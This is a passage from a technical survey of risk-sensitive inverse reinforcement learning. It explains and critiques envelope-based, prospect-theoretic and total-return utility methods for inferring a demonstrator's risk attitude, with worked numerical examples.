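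### Preparing for an event and reacting to it

The model of the environment is also a special one, in which a new disturbance arrives every $N$ time steps and stays constant in between. In the driving game, for example, a leading car starts a new manoeuvre every 1.5 seconds, and the participant has to follow it closely without hitting it.

Majumdar and colleagues divide the demonstrator's plan around each disturbance into two phases. In the "prepare" phase, the driver does not yet know the next manoeuvre and can only move to a position from which any manoeuvre would be manageable, perhaps by dropping back. In the "react" phase, the driver knows the manoeuvre, so the plan can contain a different response to each one.

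In the original version, the driver looks ahead to only one disturbance. This lets Majumdar and colleagues learn the costs separately from the risk attitude, in three steps:

1. After the disturbance, nothing in the planned future is uncertain, so the risk attitude plays no role. The learner infers the cost weights from the react phases with ordinary IRL.
2. The record contains only the response to the manoeuvre that really occurred. With the inferred costs, the learner computes how the driver would have responded to each of the others.
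3. The learner now has the cost of every possible manoeuvre and can make a cut in the risk envelope, as it does for a single decision.

The first step separates costs from risk neatly, but only because the driver's horizon is short. A driver who also thought about the next manoeuvre would prepare for it while reacting to the current one, so their risk attitude would affect the react phase too.

When Singh and colleagues let the driver look ahead to several disturbances, the second step changes from a linear program to a non-convex problem that they consider intractable. With four manoeuvres and two stages, the learner observes the response to only one of the four possible first manoeuvres. Each of the three missing responses depends on the driver's plans for four further manoeuvres, and those plans depend on the unknown risk envelope. The problem is non-convex because the optimality conditions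 are non-linear in all these unobserved quantities.

### An envelope with movable faces

They replace the cuts with an envelope whose faces have fixed directions but adjustable positions. The modeller first picks $M$ direction vectors $a_1,\dots,a_M$. The envelope is then

$$\mathcal P_r=\{v\in\Delta:\ a_j^{\top}v\le b_j-r_j,\quad j=1,\dots,M\},$$

where $\Delta$ is the probability simplex and $b_j$ is the largest value that $a_j^{\top}v$ takes on it. When every offset $r_j$ is zero, the envelope is the whole simplex. Raising an offset pushes the corresponding face inwards. If $a_1$ picks out the probability of a call from A, then $b_1=1$, and an offset of 0.75 gives the limit $q_A\le 1/4$ that the learner derived from the courier's first day.

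Singh and colleagues call this model semi-parametric. It has a finite number of parameters, but with enough directions it can represent any envelope with flat sides. In the driving game they use eight directions, which set an upper and a lower limit on the probability of each of the four manoeuvres. These limits can represent CVaR exactly, but they can't represent a driver's belief only that acceleration and braking together have a probability of at most 0.4, because it limits the sum of two probabilities rather than each one separately.

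The learner must also allow for mistakes, so Singh and colleagues use a version of the Boltzmann model in which the risk of an action takes the place of its expected cost. This requires a sum over everything the demonstrator could have done. To keep the sum manageable, they restrict the driver to a finite list of candidate trajectories, each a fixed sequence of steering and pedal inputs that lasts a whole stage. The learner then works backwards:

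1. At the last stage, it computes the risk of each candidate trajectory by finding the worst distribution in $\mathcal P_r$. It does this for every possible history of trajectories and disturbances.
2. One stage earlier, it takes each candidate and each disturbance, and adds the immediate cost to a soft minimum of the risks at the next stage. It then applies the risk measure to these totals.
3. It repeats this until it reaches the present, where every candidate $\hat u$ has a risk $\tilde\tau(\hat u)$.
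4. It gives each candidate a probability proportional to $\exp(-\beta\tilde\tau(\hat u))$.

Steps 1 to 3 are a soft Bellman recursion. The Bellman recursion is the standard way to solve a problem with many stages by starting from the last one. For a trajectory $\hat u$ at stage $t$ it reads

$$\tilde\tau_t(\hat u)=\rho^r\Big(C_t(\hat u)+\operatorname*{softmin}_{\hat u'}\tilde\tau_{t+1}(\hat u')\Big),$$

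where $C_t$ is the cost of the stage and $\rho^r$ is the risk measure with envelope $\mathcal P_r$. The soft minimum, $-\log\sum\exp(-\tilde\tau)$, replaces the ordinary minimum so that the result changes smoothly with the parameters. If the next stage offers risks of 4 and 6, it equals 3.87 instead of 4. In their experiments, Singh and colleagues found another version more stable, which averages the risks using the Boltzmann probabilities. With $\beta=1$ that version gives 4.24, as if the driver expected to make some mistakes later.

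Finally, the learner replaces each observed trajectory with the nearest candidate on the list and uses maximum likelihood estimation to find the offsets $r$ and weights $c$ that make these candidates most probable. In the earlier choice between a gamble and a sure cost of 4, using the gamble's CVaR of 5 instead of its mean raises the probability of choosing the sure cost from 0.12 to 0.73 at $\beta=1$.

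### Which guarantees disappear

Singh and colleagues state that the likelihood method lacks both guarantees of the cut-based method. The fitted envelope may exclude distributions that the demonstrator takes seriously, and its predictions need not become exact however many demonstrations there are.

The search may also fail to find the best parameters. The likelihood is non-convex, so the search can stop at a local optimum. The likelihood also has kinks where the worst distribution jumps from one corner of the envelope to another. Singh and colleagues handle these with small practical fixes, such as moving a face inwards by 0.01 when it no longer touches the envelope.

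In return, the method can handle several stages and imperfect behaviour. Majumdar and colleagues' original algorithm permanently rules out distributions that conflict with an observed action, so they warn that if someone changes from risk-averse to risk-neutral partway through, it will still classify that person as risk-averse. A likelihood weighs all the evidence together, so one odd action doesn't permanently rule out any distribution. Singh and colleagues consider the trade-off worthwhile because the fitted model predicted the behaviour of most of their ten drivers better than a risk-neutral model did.

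### What the modeller still has to choose

Singh and colleagues need no formula for the risk measure, but the modeller must still make several other choices:

- **Features.** The driving model has six, covering distance, relative speed, jerky acceleration and the edges of the road. Singh and colleagues also set the numbers that determine how steeply each one rises.
- **Face directions.** They use the eight described above, and suggest that the older method's cuts could supply better ones.
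- **Candidate trajectories.** A clustering algorithm groups each participant's recorded inputs into 15 candidates for the first stage and 5 for the second. With four manoeuvres per stage, the learner evaluates $15\times4\times5\times4=1{,}200$ combinations for each decision.
- **Reaction delay.** The model needs to know how each stage divides into preparing and reacting. Singh and colleagues write that the learner would infer this from the demonstrations, but in the experiment they set it by hand, with 0.7 seconds to prepare and 0.8 to react.
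- **Horizon.** They assume that drivers look two stages ahead, or three seconds.
- **Boltzmann temperature.** The search covers only the offsets and the weights, so the modeller has to set $\beta$.

The assumed temperature can greatly change the inferred risk attitude. Suppose someone faces the same gamble ten times and chooses the sure cost nine times. If the learner knows the costs and sets $\beta=1$, the best-fitting person treats the bad outcome as having a probability of up to 0.62. With $\beta=2$ the figure is 0.51, and with $\beta=0.5$ it is 0.84. In ordinary IRL, the learner can often compensate for a wrong temperature by scaling all the rewards. Here the weights must sum to 1, so some of the error may distort the inferred envelope instead.

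Because each candidate trajectory in the list is a fixed sequence of inputs, the simplified driver is also assumed to commit to a whole stage before knowing the next manoeuvre. This removes the separate reactions that gave the prepare-react model its name. A real driver's recorded inputs may include a response to the leader's braking, and the likelihood treats that response as planned in advance.

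The timing of the disturbances matters too. In the first version of the game, a bar on the screen counted down to the next manoeuvre. Majumdar and colleagues expect that without the bar, cautious drivers might keep a large constant distance instead of dropping back just before each manoeuvre. The model does not cover drivers who are unsure when the next manoeuvre will come.

### How general is the environment?

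Lazzati and Metelli object that the prepare-react model is less expressive than an MDP because all states and actions at a given stage share the same randomness. For example, the leading car is equally likely to brake whether the follower is close behind or far away. Singh and colleagues told their participants this, so the assumption suits the experiment, but on a real road a driver might well brake because someone is tailgating. Singh and colleagues name such interaction as a topic for future work.

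A modeller can weaken the objection by adding disturbances to the list. Suppose a slow car skids with probability 0.1 and a fast one with probability 0.3. Three shared disturbances reproduce this: the road is slippery enough for any car to skid (0.1), slippery enough only for a fast car (0.2), or safe for both (0.7). The driver's speed then changes the effects of the disturbances but not their probabilities. But each extra disturbance adds a dimension to the risk envelope and more branches to the tree of possible futures. In a large MDP, where many states and actions have their own probabilities, the list could quickly become too long for the method to handle.

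## How do prospect-theoretic methods infer a demonstrator's risk attitude?

The methods in the previous two sections treat a cautious demonstrator as someone who gives extra weight to the probabilities of bad outcomes. Behavioural economists usually start instead from how strongly people feel gains and losses. The conference paper *Gradient-based inverse risk-sensitive reinforcement learning* (2017) introduced a method based on this idea, which Ratliff and Mazumdar then extended. Their learner works in an ordinary MDP, where every action in every state can have its own transition probabilities, so it doesn't need a list of shared disturbances, but it must be given the rewards.

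### The value function

Ratliff and Mazumdar begin with the prospect-theoretic value function:

$$v(y)=\begin{cases}k_+\,(y-y_0)^{\zeta_+} & \text{if } y>y_0\\ -k_-\,(y_0-y)^{\zeta_-} & \text{if } y\le y_0\end{cases}$$

Outcomes $y$ are rewards here, so costs are negative. The reference point $y_0$ separates gains from losses. A demonstrator with $k_-$ larger than $k_+$ is loss-averse. The exponents $\zeta_+$ and $\zeta_-$ set the curvature. When both are below 1, the curve is S-shaped, concave for gains and convex for losses, so sensitivity falls as gains and losses grow.

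With $y_0=0$, $k_+=1$, $k_-=3$ and both exponents equal to 0.5, a gain of 4 is worth 2 and a loss of 4 is worth −6. A gain of 16 is worth 4, only twice as much as a gain of 4.

This curve is infinitely steep at the reference point, which causes trouble for any algorithm that relies on slopes. Ratliff and Mazumdar therefore introduce a smoothed version, the ℓ-prospect function, which adds a small constant $\epsilon$ inside the power and subtracts the resulting offset:

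$$v(y)=k_+\,(y-y_0+\epsilon)^{\zeta_+}-k_+\,\epsilon^{\zeta_+}\quad\text{for gains},$$

with the mirror image for losses. With $\epsilon=0.01$, the gain of 4 is worth 1.90 and the loss of 4 is worth −5.71, so little changes away from zero. At zero, the slope is now 5 on the side of gains and 15 on the side of losses.

### Valuing a gamble

To value a gamble, prospect theory would average $v$ over the outcomes. Ratliff and Mazumdar instead use the utility-based shortfall, a construction that the mathematicians Hans Föllmer and Alexander Schied developed for finance. The value of an uncertain reward $Y$ is the number $z$ that solves

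$$\mathbb E[v(Y-z)]=v_0.$$

The constant $v_0$ is the acceptance level, which is zero in all the experiments. The value $z$ is then the point where pleasant and unpleasant surprises balance.

Consider again the gamble that costs 10 with probability 0.2 and nothing otherwise. With the parameters above, its value is −3.6. If the demonstrator expects −3.6, paying nothing is a pleasant surprise of 3.6 and paying 10 is an unpleasant surprise of 6.4, and

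$$0.8\times\sqrt{3.6}=0.2\times 3\times\sqrt{6.4}.$$

This demonstrator prefers the gamble to a sure cost of 4. If both exponents were 1 and loss aversion were unchanged, the gamble's value would be −4.29, and the demonstrator would choose the sure cost.

The outcomes count as gains or losses relative to $z$, not relative to the demonstrator's present wealth. This has a consequence that Ratliff and Mazumdar do not discuss. If every outcome rises or falls by the same amount, $z$ moves by that amount too, and the ranking of the options stays the same. Compare these two choices:

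- a sure gain of 5, or an even chance of gaining 10 or nothing
- a sure loss of 5, or an even chance of losing 10 or nothing

People in experiments typically take the sure gain in the first choice and the gamble in the second. But the second choice is the first with 10 subtracted from every outcome, so the shortfall model must predict the same answer for both. With the parameters above, it assigns the gambles values of 1 and −9 and predicts the sure option both times.

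The model therefore can't produce the pattern that Ratliff and Mazumdar use to motivate it, at least when the reference point is the status quo. It does fit people who judge outcomes against what they expected, and Ratliff and Mazumdar list recent expectations among the reference points people use.

### Surprises in Q-learning

The same balance of surprises appears in Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns by trial and error how good each action is. It keeps a table of estimates $Q(s,a)$. After each step it computes the temporal-difference error, the gap between what happened and what the table predicted:

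$$y_t=r_t+\gamma\max_{a}Q(s_{t+1},a)-Q(s_t,a_t).$$

Ordinary Q-learning adds a fraction $\alpha_t$ of this error to the old estimate. The risk-sensitive version first passes the error through the value function:

$$Q(s_t,a_t)\leftarrow Q(s_t,a_t)+\alpha_t\,[\,v(y_t)-v_0\,].$$

Suppose the gamble's value in the table is −2, its true mean. A cost of 10 produces an error of −8, which $v$ turns into about −8.5, and a cost of zero produces an error of 2, which becomes 1.4. The average adjustment is $0.2\times(-8.5)+0.8\times 1.4$, or about −0.6, so the estimate falls. It settles at −3.6, where the average adjustment is zero. In a longer problem, each action's value depends on the values of what follows, which are adjusted in the same way, so the valuation is nested like the dynamic risk measures in the previous section.

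Applying $v$ to the temporal-difference error accounts for uncertainty in both the reward and the next state, because the error includes the next state's value. Applying $v$ only to the reward would be simpler, but it would miss the risk that an action with a fixed reward leads at random to a good or a bad state. Ratliff and Mazumdar add that transforming the reward can make the algorithm converge poorly.

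Shen and colleagues, whose model they build on, compared the two designs on human data. Thirty people played 80 rounds of an investment game, making three linked decisions per round to invest 0, 1, 2 or 3 euros. Seventeen mainly followed the path with the highest average return, and six mainly followed a path that lost money on average. Shen and colleagues scored each model with the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards fit and penalises extra parameters, so a lower score is better. The score was 500 lower than for ordinary Q-learning when the value function acted on the temporal-difference error, but only 23 lower when it acted on the reward. This is good evidence that the curvature belongs on the temporal-difference error rather than the reward, at least in a task that people learn by playing.

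Shen and colleagues also proved that the risk-sensitive updates converge if the slope of $v$ stays between two positive bounds. The ordinary prospect function breaks this condition at the reference point. Ratliff and Mazumdar relaxed the condition so that the slope needs bounds only over the range of errors that can occur when rewards are bounded. They showed that the ℓ-prospect function meets this new condition for any parameters.

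### From observed actions to parameters

The learner in the inverse problem sees states and actions and wants the parameters $\theta=(k_-,k_+,\zeta_-,\zeta_+)$. It assumes that the demonstrator has finished learning and acts on the final table $Q$. From a starting guess, it repeats these steps:

1. Compute the table $Q$ that a demonstrator with the current parameters would reach.
2. Convert the table into action probabilities with the Boltzmann model.
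3. Measure the loss, which is the negative log-likelihood of the observed actions.
4. Calculate how the loss changes with each parameter, and move the parameters in the direction that lowers it.

Step 4 is the hard one, because $Q$ has no explicit formula. It is a fixed point, defined only by the condition that the average adjustment is zero. Ratliff and Mazumdar differentiate that condition. If $\phi(s,a)$ is the rate at which $Q(s,a)$ changes with a parameter, then

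$$\mathbb E\Big[\frac{\partial v}{\partial\theta}(y)+v'(y)\big(\gamma\,\phi(s',a^*)-\phi(s,a)\big)\Big]=0,$$

where $a^*$ is the best action in the next state $s'$. The first term is the direct effect of the parameter on how the demonstrator feels about a surprise. The other term is the indirect effect, because changing the table changes the surprises themselves. This equation is again a fixed point, and the learner can solve it by repeated updates just as it solved for $Q$. The gradient exists for all parameters except a set of measure zero, which a random starting guess will almost never hit.

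Suppose a demonstrator faces the gamble ten times and chooses the sure cost of 4 in nine of them. The learner starts from the parameters above, with $\beta=4$. The gamble is worth −3.6, so the model gives the sure cost a probability of 0.17. The derivative shows that raising $k_-$ by 0.1 lowers the gamble's value by about 0.15, so the learner raises $k_-$. If it adjusts nothing else, it stops with $k_-$ near 3.65, where the model gives the sure cost a probability of 0.9.

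Other parameters fit these ten choices equally well. For example, setting both exponents to 1 and $k_-$ to 3.34 gives the same probability. The learner needs choices between gambles with different probabilities to separate loss aversion from curvature.

When the acceptance level and the reference point are zero, even unlimited data cannot determine $k_+$ and $k_-$ separately, because doubling both doubles $v$ everywhere and leaves the solution of $\mathbb E[v(Y-z)]=0$ unchanged. The learner can at best find their ratio.

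### The Grid World and ride-sharing experiments

Ratliff and Mazumdar tested the method on simulated demonstrators in two environments. In both, they gave the learner the rewards, the transition probabilities, the discount factor ($\gamma=0.95$), the Boltzmann parameter ($\beta=4$), a reference point of zero and an acceptance level of zero. They also chose the form of the value function, so the learner estimated only its parameters. The prospect and ℓ-prospect functions have four parameters each, and the entropic function, an exponential alternative, has one. The experiments therefore address the problem of learning the risk attitude with the reward given, one of the three learning problems in the first section. The theory also allows the learner to estimate $\gamma$ and $\beta$, but the experiments do not test this.

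The first environment is Grid World, a standard test problem in which an agent moves between squares. The agent moves in its chosen direction with probability 0.93 and in each of the seven other directions with probability 0.01. One kind of final square gives a reward of 1 and another gives −1. Along the way, dark squares give −0.1 and the rest give 0.1. Ratliff and Mazumdar created five types of agent, from one that seeks risk in gains to one that is strongly loss-averse, and recorded 1,000 trajectories from each. Because the search can stop at a local optimum, they ran it from five random starting points and kept the best result.

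They measured success by the total variation distance between the true and learned policies in each state, which is the share of probability that must move between actions to turn one policy into the other. The average distance was between 0.010 and 0.013 for the ℓ-prospect function, between 0.015 and 0.047 for the ordinary prospect function, and at most about 0.002 for the entropic function. The ordinary prospect function was also slower, probably because it is steep at zero.

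These distances are small, but they compare policies, and a learner can match the policy with the wrong parameters, as the ten choices above show. Ratliff and Mazumdar report that the learner recovered the true entropic function in every case, but they do not report how close the estimated parameters were to the true ones for the two prospect functions.

Another test examined what happens when the learner assumes a different form of function from the demonstrator's. The demonstrator had a prospect function with $k_-=2$, $k_+=1$, $\zeta_-=0.9$ and $\zeta_+=0.7$, and the learner fitted each of the three forms to 10,000 samples. The average distance was 0.015 for the prospect and ℓ-prospect functions and 0.054 for the entropic function, which curves the same way everywhere and so can't reproduce the demonstrator's S shape. Yet all three learned policies had the same most likely path as the demonstrator,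 so matching that path is evidently a weak test of whether the learner has the right account of risk.

The second environment is the ride-sharing problem from the first section, with surge multipliers of 1.0, 1.4, 1.8 and 2.2. Waiting carries a small fixed penalty, and a passenger who is still waiting in the last period has to ride. Ratliff and Mazumdar used two weeks of prices from November 2016, for one route at 5 a.m., to estimate how the multiplier changes. A multiplier of 1.0 persists with probability 0.876, and one of 2.2 with probability 0.552. On average, riding gives a positive reward at multipliers of 1.0 and 1.4 and a negative reward at 1.8 and 2.2.

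For simulated passengers with three different risk attitudes, the average distance between the true and learned policies was 0.006 to 0.013 with the prospect function and about 0.001 with the entropic function. The effect of risk aversion on the passengers is less clear, because Ratliff and Mazumdar write in the text that more risk-averse passengers are more likely to take the ride but describe the opposite trend in the figure caption. They left this experiment out of the later journal version.

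Every demonstrator was simulated, so the experiments show that the algorithm can find parameters that reproduce behaviour when its assumptions hold, but they do not test whether people behave like the model. Shen and colleagues' investment game is still the best evidence on that question.

### Does the model capture distorted probabilities?

Prospect theory also holds that people distort probabilities. Ratliff and Mazumdar note that their valuation can capture this when a gamble has two possible outcomes. Any value between the two outcomes is then a weighted average of them, and the learner can treat the weights as subjective probabilities. The demonstrator who values the gamble at −3.6 acts like a risk-neutral person who thinks the chance of losing 10 is 0.36 instead of 0.2.

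With three outcomes, two weights are free, so a single value no longer determines them. Even with two outcomes, the weight may depend on the stakes, whereas the distortion in prospect theory depends on the probabilities and not on the amounts. For example, the demonstrator in the wrong-model test treats a 0.2 chance of losing 10 as a 0.38 chance, but a 0.2 chance of losing 1 as a 0.25 chance.

The direction of the distortion is a further problem. When both exponents equal $\zeta$, the subjective odds of the bad outcome are

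$$\frac{w}{1-w}=\left(\frac{k_-}{k_+}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\zeta}.$$

Without loss aversion and with $\zeta=0.5$, this squares the true odds, so a 0.2 chance of losing counts as 0.06 and a 0.8 chance as 0.94. People typically do the reverse and exaggerate small probabilities. Shen and colleagues found the same effect, and showed that the familiar distortion for gains requires a curve that is convex for gains and concave for losses, the opposite of the usual S. They argue that the usual S matches how prospect theory weights losses, but the standard weighting functions exaggerate small probabilities of losses as well as gains. Loss aversion can hide the problem for losses, as when it raises the weight from 0.06 to 0.36, but it does so by making every bad outcome count for more.

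One fix is to include explicit probability weights in the shortfall. *Preference Robust Generalized Shortfall Risk Measure Based on the Cumulative Prospect Theory* (2021) defines such a measure for financial losses, on the grounds that the ordinary shortfall has the same drawbacks as expected utility theory. An inverse method based on this measure would have more parameters to estimate.

### Is the valuation a convex risk measure?

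Ratliff and Mazumdar describe their valuations as convex risk measures. Convexity is weaker than coherence and requires the risk of a mixture of two positions to be at most the corresponding average of their separate risks, so diversification does not increase risk. They cite Föllmer and Schied for the result that any continuous, strictly increasing value function yields a convex measure.

This claim is too strong as stated. *Star-shaped Risk Measures* (2021), which also cites Föllmer and Schied, states that the shortfall measure is convex if and only if the utility function is concave. *Submodular risk measures* (2026) defines the Föllmer–Schied shortfall with a convex loss function, which corresponds to a concave utility function with the signs reversed. An S-shaped utility function is convex for losses, so it is not concave and its shortfall measure is not convex.

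Diversification can make a position look worse to a prospect-theoretic demonstrator. For example, suppose two gambles each lose 10 with probability 0.2, in events that can't both happen. The demonstrator with exponents of 0.5 and threefold loss aversion values each gamble at −3.6. Half of each gamble together loses 5 with probability 0.4, which the demonstrator values at −4.

This mistake does not affect the algorithm's convergence, because the proofs require $v$ to be increasing with a bounded slope and don't use convexity. But the framework of the previous two sections does not apply, since a demonstrator with an S-shaped value function has no risk envelope for a learner to find. The two approaches overlap when both exponents are 1 and losses weigh at least as much as gains, because the value function is then concave and the risk measure is coherent.

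### Assumed forms and computing costs

Singh and colleagues object that the method has to fix its risk measure and utility function in advance. This is partly right, because the learner estimates the utility function's parameters but can only find functions of the chosen form. Fitting several forms and comparing them, as Ratliff and Mazumdar do, helps only if one of them is roughly right. However, the parameters are few and each has a plain meaning, such as how much more a loss hurts than a gain, while an inferred risk envelope can be hard to interpret.

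Singh and colleagues also object to the amount of computation required. At every step of the search, the learner must solve the whole decision problem again for the new parameters, which is slow when there are many states. They concede that this is standard in maximum-entropy IRL, the family of methods that fit a Boltzmann model to demonstrations. They avoid it by assuming that the demonstrator plans only a few seconds ahead, which suits driving but would not suit a passenger whose decision to wait depends on prices many periods later. Ratliff and Mazumdar reduce the computation by adjusting step sizes automatically, which makes larger problems feasible but does not remove the difficulty.

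### Cumulative prospect theory and a roundabout

Cumulative prospect theory, which Tversky and Kahneman published in 1992, handles any number of outcomes. It averages the value function with decision weights that depend on an outcome's rank. For gains, a common choice starts from the weighting function

$$w(p)=\frac{p^{\gamma}}{\big(p^{\gamma}+(1-p)^{\gamma}\big)^{1/\gamma}},$$

where $\gamma$ is now a distortion parameter and not the discount factor. The weight of an outcome is $w$ of the probability of doing at least that well, minus $w$ of the probability of doing better. Suppose the best, middle and worst of three gains have probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. With $\gamma=0.5$, their weights are about 0.20, 0.40 and 0.41, so both extremes count for more than they should. At $\gamma=1$ there is no distortion.

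Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2019) fitted prospect theory to real drivers in *Interpretable Modelling of Driving Behaviors in Interactive Driving Scenarios*. Their data contain 67 encounters in which one driver wants to enter a roundabout and another car is already in it. The entering driver can yield, which always works, or try to pass, which succeeds only if the other driver gives way.

The rewards are unknown in this case, so the learner works in two stages. It first uses ordinary maximum-entropy IRL on trajectories with no decision between yielding and passing to infer how drivers weigh speed, acceleration, jerkiness and safety. It then holds those weights fixed and fits the curvature of the value function and the distortion parameter to the drivers' decisions. Majumdar and colleagues used a similar separation, inferring costs from the phases of driving in which risk attitude plays no role.

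The fitted curvature exponent was 0.98, which makes the value function almost linear, and the distortion parameter was 0.67. A driver with these values treats a chance of 0.1 as about 0.17 and a chance of 0.9 as about 0.76. Taken at face value, these estimates imply that the drivers' risk attitude came almost entirely from distorted probabilities, which the shortfall method represents badly.

This result may not be reliable. Sun and colleagues calculated the probability that the other car would yield with a simple formula based on which car would reach the crossing point sooner. If drivers judge this probability differently, the method will count the difference as distortion. The printed formula for the value of passing also appears to swap the two weights, applying the weight for a yielding car to the outcome in which it does not yield. If their program does the same, the fitted parameter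 does not have its usual meaning.

The model predicted 95 per cent of decisions correctly, compared with 82 per cent for a rule based only on arrival times. A neural network reached 97 per cent when its training and test data contained moments from the same encounters, and 65 per cent when they did not. Sun and colleagues did not test a risk-neutral model with the same inferred rewards, so the result does not show how much of the accuracy comes from prospect theory.

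### Learning rewards and distortion together in a game

Tian, Sun and Tomizuka (2020), in *Bounded Risk-Sensitive Markov Games*, infer the rewards and the distortion at the same time. A Markov game is an MDP with several decision-makers. In their game, two people cross a room to different exits and try not to collide. The moves are deterministic, so the only uncertainty is what the other person will do.

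Each person predicts the other's behavior by reasoning to a limited depth. A level-0 person accommodates the other's next move, a level-1 person assumes that the other is at level 0, and a level-2 person assumes that the other is at level 1. Level-1 and level-2 people evaluate each action with cumulative prospect theory and choose through a Boltzmann model, so the probability distortion acts on their beliefs about the other person. Level-1 people expect the other to give way, so two of them often collide. When they underweight the likely event that the other gives way, they become more careful and collide less. With the same distortion, level-2 people become bolder and do worse.

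The learner estimates 25 reward values and a distortion parameter for each person by searching for the parameters that make the observed moves most probable. It updates its belief about each person's level after every move. Tian and colleagues generated 100 pairs of trajectories from their own model and repeated the learning 25 times. The learner identified the two people's levels correctly in 86 and 92 per cent of cases, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing between two levels. The correlation between inferred and true rewards was 0.87 for one person and 0.89 for the other. For a risk-neutral maximum-entropy method, the correlations were 0.62 and 0.46.

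The risk-neutral method may have scored lower for reasons other than its treatment of risk. It also lacked the levels of reasoning, and it assumed that each person knew the other's whole path in advance.

The inferred risk attitude also covers only part of prospect theory. The convergence proof requires every reward to be at least 1, and the reference point is zero, so no outcome counts as a loss and the learner cannot detect loss aversion. The learner also does not estimate the curvature exponent, which was 0.7 in the simulations.

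Raising all rewards above 1 to satisfy the proof can also change the behaviour that the model predicts. *Reinforcement Learning Beyond Expectation* (2021) points out that values in cumulative prospect theory usually violate translation invariance. For example, someone who values gains by their square root prefers a sure 4 to an even chance of 9 or nothing. Adding 16 to every outcome makes the same person prefer the gamble. Shifting the rewards may therefore change the rewards and distortion that the learner infers from real people.

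## How is a utility over total return learned from demonstrations?

Someone who judges totals by a curved utility may change their choice when every outcome rises by the same amount. Money they have already earned raises every outcome in this way, so their next choice can depend on how well they have done so far. Lazzati and Metelli build their model of the demonstrator around this dependence. A task has $H$ steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1, and the demonstrator follows a policy that achieves

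$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb E_\pi\Big[U\Big(\sum_{h=1}^{H} r_h(s_h,a_h)\Big)\Big].$$

The demonstrator adds up the rewards and then applies a utility function $U$ to the total. $U$ is continuous and strictly increasing, and the conventions $U(0)=0$ and $U(H)=H$ fix its scale. Each policy produces a lottery over totals, and the demonstrator ranks these lotteries by expected utility. The model therefore shares the weaknesses of expected utility theory, including that it cannot represent a demonstrator who distorts probabilities.

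### Why past winnings matter

In Lazzati and Metelli's example, a person reaches the same state with either nothing or 1,000 euros, depending on the route taken. The person then chooses between a safe action that pays 50 euros and a risky one that pays either 150 euros or nothing. Lazzati and Metelli expect most people to choose the safe action if they have nothing and the risky one if they have 1,000 euros, a pattern economists call decreasing risk aversion.

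Suppose the gamble pays off with probability 0.4 and the person's utility is the square root of their total. With nothing in hand, the safe action has an expected utility of $\sqrt{50}=7.07$ and the gamble $0.4\times\sqrt{150}=4.90$, so the person takes the safe action. With 1,000 euros, the safe action has an expected utility of $\sqrt{1050}=32.40$ and the gamble $0.4\times\sqrt{1150}+0.6\times\sqrt{1000}=32.54$, so the person gambles, although neither their utility function nor the gamble has changed.

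This person's policy is non-Markovian, meaning that it depends on more than the current state and step. Lazzati and Metelli argue that earlier IRL models cannot represent such a policy. This is true of the nested risk measures and the shortfall valuation in the previous sections, because both are translation invariant and past winnings cancel from every comparison. Among utilities over the total, past winnings cancel only for linear and exponential ones.

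A policy that ignores past rewards can have a lower average utility than one that takes them into account. In a five-step task, for example, utility runs from 0 to 5. Chance first gives the demonstrator a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability, and the demonstrator then chooses between a sure 0.5 and an even chance of 1 or nothing. Their utility is 0 for a total of 0, 2.1 for 0.5, 2.2 for 1, 2.3 for 1.5 and 4.4 for 2. If the first reward was 0, the sure reward gives an average utility of 2.1 and the gamble 1.1. If it was 1, the sure reward gives 2.3 and the gamble 3.3. Taking the sure reward after a 0 and the gamble after a 1 gives an average of 2.7, but a policy that ignores the first reward gets only 2.2, however it chooses.

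Lazzati and Metelli use a four-step version of this task to prove that a loss of 0.5 is possible. Their printed numbers do not quite work, because one of the utilities must satisfy an equation with no real solution, and the largest loss their version allows is about 0.45. Adding the fifth step repairs the proof by allowing higher utilities. The task was designed to make the past matter, so the result does not show how large the loss usually is.

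When transitions are deterministic, the utility does not affect the demonstrator's choices. Demonstrations from such an environment are therefore consistent with every utility, and the learner can infer nothing from them about the demonstrator's attitude to risk.

### Adding past winnings to the state

To compute the best non-Markovian policy, Lazzati and Metelli use a construction that Nicole Bäuerle and Ulrich Rieder published in 2014. It replaces each state $s$ with pairs $(s,y)$, where $y$ is the original reward collected so far. An action leads from $(s,y)$ to $(s',\,y+r(s,a))$ with the original probability of reaching $s'$. In the new problem, the demonstrator receives no reward until the last step, when the reward is the utility of the total original reward.

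The result is an ordinary MDP, which a computer can solve by working backwards from the last step. In the euro example, the state splits into $(s,0)$ and $(s,1000)$, each with its own best action. Unlike the courier who applied CVaR to a total cost, the demonstrator is also time-consistent, because every later choice maximises the same expected utility as the original plan.

The drawback is that there can be too many pairs, because different histories can produce different totals. With 20 states, 5 actions and 5 steps, there could be $100^5$, or ten billion, totals. Lazzati and Metelli therefore round each reward to a multiple of a small number $\epsilon_0$. With $\epsilon_0=0.01$, only 501 totals between 0 and 5 remain. Rounding changes each reward by at most 0.005 and the total by at most 0.025. This has little effect if the utility has a maximum slope $L$, because the utility then changes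 by at most $0.025L$.

Older IRL methods could in principle also add past winnings to the state. Lazzati and Metelli argue that this would create far too many states, and that a model of behaviour designed for the original states may not be realistic in the new ones. Rounding the winnings would keep the number of states manageable for the older methods too, so the argument about realism is stronger. It applies to Ratliff and Mazumdar's prospect-theoretic demonstrator, who would ignore past winnings even if the state included them.

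### The utilities that fit a choice

Lazzati and Metelli define utility learning as the problem of finding $U$ when the learner knows the reward and observes the demonstrator's policy. One of their examples has two steps, so $U(2)=2$, and offers a choice between two options:

| | Total of 1 | Total of 1.5 | Total of 2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.35 |
| Option B | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 1.40 |

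The demonstrator chooses A. This is optimal if A's expected utility is at least as high as B's, which simplifies to

$$U(1.5)\le\tfrac23\,\big(1+U(1)\big).$$

The feasible set contains every increasing utility that satisfies this inequality. It excludes the risk-neutral utility, which would need 1.5 to be at most 1.33. A convex utility with $U(1)=0.2$ and $U(1.5)=0.7$ fits. So does a utility with $U(1)=1.4$ and $U(1.5)=1.5$, which rises steeply, almost levels off and then rises again. Lazzati and Metelli prove that even the complete policy in one environment can be consistent with utilities this different.

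They also present two algorithms for the realistic case where the learner has only a limited number of recorded trajectories, from one or more environments. The algorithms take the rewards as known and estimate the transition probabilities with a simulator that samples a next state for any given state, action and step.

### CATY-UL tests a given utility

CATY-UL, short for "Compatibility for Utility Learning", takes a candidate utility and decides whether it fits. For each environment it does the following:

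1. It draws the same number of simulated transitions for every state, action and step, and estimates the transition probabilities from them.
2. It computes the total reward of each recorded trajectory and averages the candidate utility of these totals. This estimates how well the demonstrator did by the candidate's standard.
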